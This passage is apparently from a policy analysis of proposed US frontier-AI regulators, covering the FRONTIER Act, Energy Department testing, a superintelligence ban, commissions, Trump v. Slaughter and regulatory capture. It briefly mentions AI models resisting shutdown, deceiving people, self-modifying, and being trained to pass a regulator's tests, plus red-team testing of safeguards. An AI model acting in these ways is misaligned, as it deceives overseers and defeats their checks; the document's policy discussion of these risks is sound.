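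Had the FRONTIER Act applied in the Fable case of June 2026, the Secretary would have had to describe the danger to Anthropic, state the conditions for lifting the order and inform Congress within three days. Anthropic would still have had little help from the courts. Judges could not review an order until it became final, except on constitutional claims, and Fable was available again after 19 days.

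The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent officials from using export controls to avoid the hearing, though they could still give another reason for the controls, such as protecting trade secrets from a foreign rival.

An emergency order covers modified versions of the model and most later models trained substantially on its outputs. This is sensible because a company could otherwise use a suspended model to train a replacement. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly work with them, so it would do little to stop anyone else who had already downloaded the model from using it.

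### Between a fine and a shutdown

The July text has a gap between routine enforcement and emergency orders. If an IVO recommends better containment, the developer must say what it intends to do, but no provision expressly requires it to follow the recommendation. The under secretary could order another assessment, but the Secretary could act only if the danger was both imminent and catastrophic.

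The Hugging Face breach would have fallen into this gap. OpenAI would probably have had to report it within 72 hours as a loss of control. But the disclosed damage was far short of a catastrophe, so the Secretary would have had weak grounds for suspending the tests. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containment because of the breach, and pressed for a committee vote in September.

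On 19 November Trahan proposed revisions that would deal with much of this problem. They would create an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary and add the power to issue corrective orders. The regulator could then tell a company to repair a faulty test environment without having to predict a disaster. Corrective orders are probably the most useful change to the bill, since most safety problems will be serious enough to fix but not to justify shutting down a model.

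### The bargain over state law

The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill targets "closely related State frontier-safety statutes", such as those of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws and their rules on the use of AI, and could still protect children. Their attorneys general could receive federal incident reports and sue developers under the federal law.

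This is much narrower than the June draft, which would have blocked state laws on the development of any AI model. Under the July wording, a state could apparently still require developers to secure their models against theft or include a way to shut them down. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, a director at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised the narrower preemption and the auditing provisions. AVERI could be expected to support the auditing provisions, but the July text is clearly an improvement in how it treats state law.

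The bill also dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, employees could report an incident confidentially but would have no new protection against losing their jobs. This is a serious omission, because so much of the evidence about Facebook came from an employee. Restoring the June language would place very little burden on developers.

Trahan's November revisions would make the federal law a minimum by preserving stronger state laws, so states could respond to dangers that Congress had missed. But Republicans may be less willing to support the revised bill, because the original version offered developers relief from state laws in return for new federal duties. The Democrats' election victories gave Trahan a stronger position in the House, but not enough votes to override a veto.

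### Testing in the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would use the Energy Department instead. Their bill, S. 2938, would give it 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most advanced AI systems. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

In classified tests, government testers would try to break through a model's safeguards as skilled attackers would, then give the developer a formal report on the risks they found. They would also develop ways of containing models and suggest forms of oversight to Congress, according to CongressDocket. The Energy Department is a reasonable choice for this work because its national laboratories, which design nuclear weapons, already have powerful computers and scientists who do secret work.

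No company could deploy an advanced system without meeting its duties under the programme, which include providing detailed information about the system's training and design. The text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, whereas the FRONTIER Act caps the fine for most violations at $1 million.

Unlike CAISI's agreements, the bill would make testing compulsory. But it does not appear to require developers to pass the tests, so a company could release a model even after an alarming report. The programme would suit a government that wants better evidence before deciding how to regulate, but it would need a separate regulator to act on the results.

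OpenAI prefers a milder approach. In June 2026, the month it published its own policy blueprint, Altman asked for more testing without mandatory approval. More money would help CAISI hire people and buy computing power, but developers could still ignore its findings.

### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), on 23 September 2026. It would create a cabinet department, permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI.

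The pause would cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It would begin immediately and end once the department was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026).

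An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave the department the further tasks of monitoring systems throughout their lives, supervising the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and overseeing the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compared with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

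This design covers dangers that a pre-release review would miss, because a company would need the department's approval at the planning stage. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the government would not have to show that a disaster was imminent before keeping a dangerous system off the market.

The bill's definitions would be hard to apply. They cover a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model might beat the average adult on most written tests but still lose to specialists, so whether the bill covers it could depend on which humans officials used for comparison. Companies need to know in advance whether a system is covered, because the penalty can be up to 20 years in prison. The earlier summary was even broader, since it included systems that only matched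 human performance.

Accounts of the bill also differ on systems that show early signs of superintelligence. According to Roll Call, Casar said the bill would ban systems with certain "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch. Treating it as a warning sign is better suited to an ability that may or may not be dangerous, because officials would only have a reason to look more closely, whereas a ban could cover ordinary coding agents that help engineers improve the software the agents run on.

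The pause could last for years. The Department of Homeland Security took in most of its 22 component agencies in March 2003, just over three months after Congress created it, but those agencies already had staff and rules. A Department of AI would inherit much less. If its rules took as long as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's main mortgage rules, the pause would last until 2030 or later. A president who disliked the technology could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

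Supporters of a long pause would see this as an advantage. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create* that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with confronting the danger but wanted a "more measured approach". Other critics told Casar that the United States shouldn't pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would begin whether or not any had been reached.

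Congress could create a department without also imposing a ban or a pause. AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) records another House bill for a cabinet department, introduced on 15 June with no cosponsors. A cabinet secretary has regular access to the president and can argue with the Commerce or Defense Secretary as an equal. The main drawback is the time and money needed to build a whole department for an industry with only a few frontier developers.

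### A commission

A commission has several members who decide by vote. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) lists 16 design points for one. Cass Sunstein is a law professor who, under President Obama, ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He favours five members because they would deliberate more and bring in more points of view than a single head.

Sunstein is confident that the commission should be able to investigate, require regular reports, write rules and impose civil penalties, with review by the courts. It should also have explicit authority to issue emergency rules and orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He also suggests a report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of the commission's creation, perhaps with a classified version. He is unsure whether the commission should license companies and whether AI companies should fund it. He would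 like it to be independent of the president, but the Supreme Court has probably made that impossible.

The outline doesn't specify which companies or models the commission would cover. Its scope could determine whether it spent its time on a few frontier developers or on every firm that sells a chatbot. Sunstein also suggests that the commission's rules should generally consider costs and benefits. This is reasonable for reporting duties, whose costs officials can estimate, but it is much harder to do when the benefit is a slightly lower chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

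Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for a body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also has five members. The commission licenses reactors, keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants and recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Resident inspectors would suit AI well, because they could see a risky test being prepared. The evaluators Amodei wants inside each company would have much the same effect.

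Nuclear licensing is a less promising template. A company applied in March 2008 for permission to build and run two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and received it in February 2012. An AI model would be obsolete long before a review of nearly four years ended. Nuclear regulators also have physical limits to check. One long-standing rule, for example, requires a reactor's operator to show that the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F if the reactor lost its coolant. There is no agreed equivalent for an AI model that might deceive its developer.

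A commission's other weakness is that it can't act without enough members. The Federal Election Commission lacked a quorum for most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020 because the Senate had not filled its vacancies. An AI commission would need a rule that let the chair issue a short emergency order alone and required the other members to vote on it within a few days.

### An industry-funded body

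Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body for AI, and a Treasury proposal also took FINRA as its model. FINRA is a private organisation, but its authority comes from federal law:

1. A 1938 statute allowed brokers to form associations that regulate their own members, if the SEC approved.
2. Congress later made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that trades securities for the public, and FINRA is now the only general association of this kind.
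3. FINRA writes rules for its members, most of which need the SEC's approval after public comment.
4. It inspects firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Members' fees and fines fund FINRA, so it doesn't depend on Congress for its budget. It can also offer salaries that a government department can't. Both advantages would help an AI regulator hire experts.

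The system depends on compulsory membership. Without it, a careless company could refuse to join, and a strict body would lose members to a lenient one. An AI version would therefore also need a statute, barring non-members from training or releasing frontier models. Membership would then be a licence in practice, because an expelled company would have to stop doing both. People who support a FINRA for AI but oppose licensing would need to explain what happens to a developer that repeatedly breaks the rules.

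FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can easily dominate it. But only a few companies build frontier models, and each would provide a large share of an AI body's money and expertise. They might write rules that suited their own methods and burdened a new competitor. Giving outsiders most of the seats on the board, as FINRA does, would help, but the body would still rely on its members to explain the technology.

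Congress would also have to put a government agency in charge. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a private regulator for horse racing because the Federal Trade Commission had too little control over the regulator's rules. Congress then let the FTC change them. In 2024 another appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body whose rules a federal official could not revise might be challenged in court on the same grounds.

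An industry-funded body would still need a government agency to supervise it, so it is not a full alternative to a government regulator. The SEC already existed when brokers began regulating themselves, and it has its own staff, investigators and power to write rules. No federal agency is ready to supervise such a body for frontier AI, so Congress would have to create both the supervisor and the industry body.

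### Which would be a new agency?

A regulator can be an agency within a department, as NHTSA is in the Transportation Department and the FDA is in the Department of Health and Human Services. Being inside or outside a department matters less than whether a statute gives the regulator its own duties and staff, and the power to make companies obey.

By that test, the Sanders–Casar department and Sunstein's commission would clearly be new agencies. OpenAI's approach would only enlarge an existing office. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would create a programme that tests models but doesn't set safety standards for them. A body like FINRA would be a private organisation, though its government supervisor might have to be a new agency.

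The FRONTIER Act is a borderline case because its July text creates an official who can write binding rules but hardly creates an office, and it leaves the power to suspend models with the Commerce Secretary. Trahan's revisions would make it much more like NHTSA, with a named office that could order a company to correct a fault. The revised bill would also be close to Korinek's AI Control Council, except that the Council would run its own audits and experiments, while the July bill leaves that work to private firms hired by developers. Congress could combine the two approaches by giving the new office CAISI's testers and the right to send them into a company without waiting for an IVO's report.

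## Independence, capture and competence

Even if Congress gave Trahan's proposed office every power it needed, the office could still regulate badly. A president could fire its head over an unwelcome decision, the companies it oversees could shape its rules to suit themselves, or its staff might not know enough to recognise a dangerous model.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The statute allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told the two commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld this limit on removing FTC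 commissioners.

The Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them at will. He identified three kinds of executive power at the FTC:

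- making rules that have the force of law
- investigating companies and deciding cases against them within the agency
- suing in federal court on behalf of the United States.

An AI commission would need at least the first two of these powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can't protect members of a commission with such powers from being fired without cause. If so, a president could fire AI commissioners for voting against a favoured company.

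The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, it let Fed governor Lisa Cook stay in office while she challenged her removal. The majority placed the Fed in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that presidents did not fully control. A president can still remove a governor for cause, but according to the law firm Paul Weiss, the cause must imply unfitness for the job, and the governor must hear the evidence and have a chance to respond.

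AI has no such history. Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, objects that a technology whose makers say it could destroy humanity needs an insulated regulator even more than monetary policy does. That is a reasonable argument about what the law should be, but the Court relied on history, not the stakes.

The ruling may leave room for Congress to protect the leaders of a body that only tested models and published the results. Roberts noted that earlier cases had distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", and he declined to define the limits of executive power. No court has yet decided whether such protection would be constitutional.

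The FTC shows how much can change when commissioners lose their protection from being fired. It has seats for five commissioners from both parties, but the firings left it with two, both from the president's party, according to the National Law Review. Lawfare reports that within days of the ruling, the commission issued a statement on AI that closely followed the White House's agenda and said the FTC's main statute could override some state AI laws. The two Republican commissioners might have issued the same statement anyway, but no Democrat was there to dissent.

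### The case for presidential control

Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also argued that commissioners who are free of the president are still subject to politics, because Congress gains influence over them. The argument about accountability has some force for AI. An order to stop training a model could affect the whole economy and the country's rivalry with China, and five unelected experts would have a weak claim to make that decision alone.

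Presidential control may also improve the quality of rules. The White House reviews the major regulations of executive agencies, but independent agencies were largely exempt. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) reports that the analysis behind independent agencies' rules tended to be weaker.

In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor defended bipartisan commissions, arguing that Congress had carefully judged which decisions to keep out of partisan hands. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, worried that presidents had also gained control of the lawmaking and judicial powers that Congress had given these agencies. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts that policy will swing more between administrations. That would be a serious problem for companies planning data centres years ahead.

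Presidential control makes most sense for broad questions, such as how much risk the country should accept in return for faster medical research. It makes much less sense for deciding whether a company's model has passed a test, because a president can use that decision to reward friends and punish critics. Outsiders could not rule out such motives when officials used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

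Tenure protection never guaranteed independence. *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook*, by the law professor Zachary Price in Notice & Comment, cites a 2023 study by Neal Devins and David Lewis that found little correlation between agencies' legal protections and their reputations for independence. Presidents could always fire attorneys general, for example, yet until recently attorneys general tried to keep prosecutions free of politics.

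Price thinks protection against dismissal matters more for ordinary staff than for commissioners. A fired commissioner can usually find another good job, while an engineer may depend on a government salary. Mukunda reports that a rule completed in February 2026 lets the administration remove this protection from about 50,000 career officials in policy roles, though opponents are challenging the rule in court. The Supreme Court has not decided how far *Slaughter* applies to lower officials. Congress may therefore still be able to protect the people who test AI models, even if it can't protect the head of their agency.

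### Substitutes for independence

In *A Federal AI Authority*, Jason Poulos, who campaigned for a House seat in Massachusetts, proposed a powerful AI commission whose members would have tenure protection. If courts did not allow that protection, the commission would rely on its own funding, staggered terms, binding standards for its decisions, and state regulators working alongside it.

Binding standards are the most promising of these. If a statute required the regulator to order repairs whenever a model failed a specified security test, an official who ignored a failure would be breaking the law. The president couldn't protect the official by adopting a favorable reading of the statute, because after *Loper Bright* judges would not defer to it. But Congress can write precise criteria only for some duties. It can easily set a deadline for reporting an accident, whereas a requirement that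 models be "adequately safe" would leave most of the decision to the president's appointee.

Courts can stop a regulator from overreaching more easily than they can make it act. A company can challenge an order against it, but since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985 courts have usually refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress could reduce the problem by setting firm deadlines and letting states sue when the agency misses them. Judges would still struggle to assess a technical safety case, and they would usually review the agency's decision only after it had taken effect.

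Congress could make political interference more visible by having career scientists publish their findings about a model and requiring the agency's head to explain publicly any decision that departs from them. The head, a presidential appointee, would still have the final say. Classified findings could go to the relevant committees of Congress instead.

Fees from developers would protect the agency from a Congress that wanted to cut its funding, but not from a hostile president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of from annual appropriations. In February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump had chosen, requested no money from the Fed for the next quarter. A fee-funded AI regulator would need a statute that required it to collect a minimum amount and spend it on testing.

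Staggered terms protect a commission's independence much less than they used to, since a president can now dismiss every member on the same day. The Congressional Research Service suggests minimum attendance rules and supermajority votes. If a five-member commission with a three-to-two party split needed four votes to act, the president's party would need at least one vote from the minority. Firing the minority members would not help if the law still required four votes. But a president who wanted no regulation could leave the seats empty. The four-vote rule could also delay an emergency order, so Congress would need a separate procedure for emergencies.

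Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to fire AI commissioners only for cause. No court could enforce the promise, so it would help only if breaking it would be politically embarrassing.

State regulators are the strongest check on a federal agency that does nothing, because no president can fire them. Illinois, for instance, requires frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits. But states have little access to classified information, and Congress can override their laws. Trahan's proposal to preserve stronger state laws would therefore also protect against a weak or politicised federal regulator.

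Outside testers could also help. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, argues that private auditors with long contracts would be harder to fire than officials and could give the public a second expert opinion. Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, wants private organisations and CAISI to measure what models can do, and elected and accountable institutions to decide how to respond. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such private organisations.

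A reader of Freedman's article replied that no consensus among testers would have delayed the government's action against Anthropic. This is a good objection to relying on testers alone, because a president can ignore an inconvenient fact even when independent tests have made it hard to hide.

### Two routes to capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Under this definition, a company that lobbies for a rule that serves the public interest has not captured its regulator, and neither has one that benefits from a mistake officials made on their own.

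Companies can shape the rules directly, for example by lobbying for an exemption. They can also influence a regulator by supplying its staff and knowledge. An official who learned to test models while working at a frontier developer, and who hopes to return, may sincerely believe that the developer's methods are the right ones. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely in industries with rapid innovation, a few rich companies, and much better information than their regulators have. The AI industry has all of these features.

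Knowledge from companies can also be useful. California requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that several had already adopted voluntarily. Those voluntary frameworks gave lawmakers a workable model, but also made the companies' own approach the starting point for regulation.

### Do the leading labs want to shut out rivals?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, accused Anthropic of trying to shape the rules in its own favour through a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack perplexing. Sacks has since made the same charge against Amodei's November plan, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

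The economics behind the charge are sound. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams needed to get a model certified, while start-ups would find certification much harder. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.4% of revenue at a company earning $5 billion, but 40% at one earning $50 million.

Supporters reply that the heaviest duties would fall only on the largest firms. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company earning $50 million would mainly have to publish reports on its models and disclose serious incidents, which should cost far less than $20 million. Regulation also would not be the main obstacle to competing at the frontier. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed said the worry about shutting out rivals made no sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

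This reply depends on where Congress sets the threshold. In October 2026 Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations. He conceded that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A training run of 10^25 operations might cost about $14 million, a tenth of the cost of a run of 10^26. Many start-ups could afford that, so his criticism of the threshold is fair. Congress could address it by adding a spending test for the costlier duties, and still create a regulator.

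Motives are a poor guide to whether a rule is good. Amodei's waiting period would also delay Anthropic, which has already postponed a training run. Sacks has interests too, since venture capitalists profit when start-ups face fewer rules. He prefers product liability to an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Relying on liability would avoid a captured agency, but it would do little to deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that cost more than it could pay.

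### What researchers have found

Research so far suggests that weak rules are a bigger worry than rules that shut out rivals. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. The use of regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence (15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13) and influence over academic research (10).

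Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small, though, and the interviews recorded opinions, not companies' actual influence. One expert dismissed the worry about competition because AI companies had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, though they since have.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 patterns of corporate influence. The articles covered negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 cases. The most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation, and cases where companies broke existing laws or disputed what they meant. The study is useful for understanding companies' tactics, but a case such as an executive complaining about red tape in a newspaper doesn't necessarily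 mean that a policy changed.

Public comments show more directly what companies tell regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. The researchers looked for signs that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence, but found little support for this in the comments alone.

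The study did not measure companies' influence through private meetings, paid lobbyists or testimony to Congress, and a count of citations cannot show what a company left out. In nine of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, the interviewees mentioned control over information, usually by withholding it. A regulator that could demand documents and run its own tests would be much less exposed to this kind of influence.

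### People, money and computers

CAISI's 2026 search for a director shows how hard it can be to hire experts without bringing in conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department replaced him during the hiring process with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. The department did not publicly explain the change, which came while Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration. Fall left after three months.

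A ban on hiring from AI companies would exclude most of the people who have trained a frontier model. A better rule would require new officials to sell their shares, stay out of decisions about their former employer, and wait a year or two before returning to the industry. These requirements would deter some candidates, so the agency would have to offer them something in return.

A federal AI agency can't match what industry pays experts. Mukunda contrasts a $1.5 million industry salary with a $150,000 government one. CAISI's whole annual budget of $10 million would pay for six people at the industry rate. Some experts will accept less for work they consider important, but they may change their minds if a president can fire them for an honest finding.

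Critics also fault the July FRONTIER Act for giving its new office no means to hire. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts above the ordinary federal scale, but the July text contained neither provision. Congress would have to appropriate the money either way, but an explicit sum and special hiring powers would give a new office a much better start.

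Testers also need computers. Renting 1,000 chips for a month at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.5 million, or 15% of CAISI's budget. The agency could use a developer's computers instead, but the developer might then see the agency's tests and train the model to pass them. Its own computers would therefore make the agency more independent as well as more capable.

A competent agency must also act quickly. Ofcom, which has far more staff than CAISI, still took 13 months to fine a suicide forum. An AI regulator should be able to update its technical tests without a new rulemaking each time, as long as the limits on what it can order stay in the statute.

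### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Critics accuse the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of being so cautious that it nearly stopped the industry from building reactors. President Trump's May 2025 order on the commission cites 133 completed reactors whose construction the government authorised between 1954 and 1978. Of the reactors authorised since then, only two had entered commercial operation. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing one design for the commission's approval.

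But the commission granted licences for 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and companies have finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those two cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The owners of two others in South Carolina gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and companies never started building the remaining ten. Natural gas had fallen from almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to under $3 in 2012, and demand for electricity was barely growing.

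Cost and demand therefore explain the lack of new reactors in the 2010s better than refused licences do. The commission may still be partly responsible, because safety rules can raise the cost of building. Demand for new AI models, by contrast, is enormous. A slow approval system would hold back models that companies were ready to sell, so a regulator with the power to approve models should have firm deadlines and publish how long its reviews take.

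The commission may now face the opposite danger. In *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Jud Mathews warns that presidential pressure for faster licensing could lead it to approve unsafe designs. Trump had fired one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, even before the *Slaughter* ruling. Mathews adds that many companies relied on the commission's caution for so long that they lost the habit of analysing risks for themselves. AI developers should therefore remain responsible for their own safety work even if a regulator approves it.

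Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974 because the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. An AI regulator inside the Commerce Department would have a similar conflict, since the department also promotes American industry.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is an example of a regulator that came to rely too heavily on a company it oversees. Manufacturers have more engineers than the agency, so the FAA lets some of their employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. By 2018 Boeing was certifying 96% of its own work, an agency official told The New York Times.

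Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. According to an early safety analysis, the software could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for the plane did not know. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

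Mukunda blames Boeing's lobbying for a more relaxed regulator. Delegation can't be the whole explanation, because the FAA had used it for decades while flying became very safe. Large American airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. The agency's more specific mistake was losing track of a critical change. In 2020 Congress tightened the system by requiring the FAA itself to approve the company engineers who do the delegated work.

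The independent verification organizations (IVOs) in the FRONTIER Act would be separate from the developers they check, which is an improvement on having Boeing employees check the company's planes. But a developer would still choose and pay its IVO. Wilf-Townsend describes an experiment by Esther Duflo and her colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors systematically underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored their work more closely, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell.

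Factory pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so the same changes might work less well for IVOs. The experiment still strengthens the case for having the government assign and pay IVOs. The government would also need enough testers of its own to repeat some of the IVOs' work, particularly when a developer changed a model after an IVO had assessed it.
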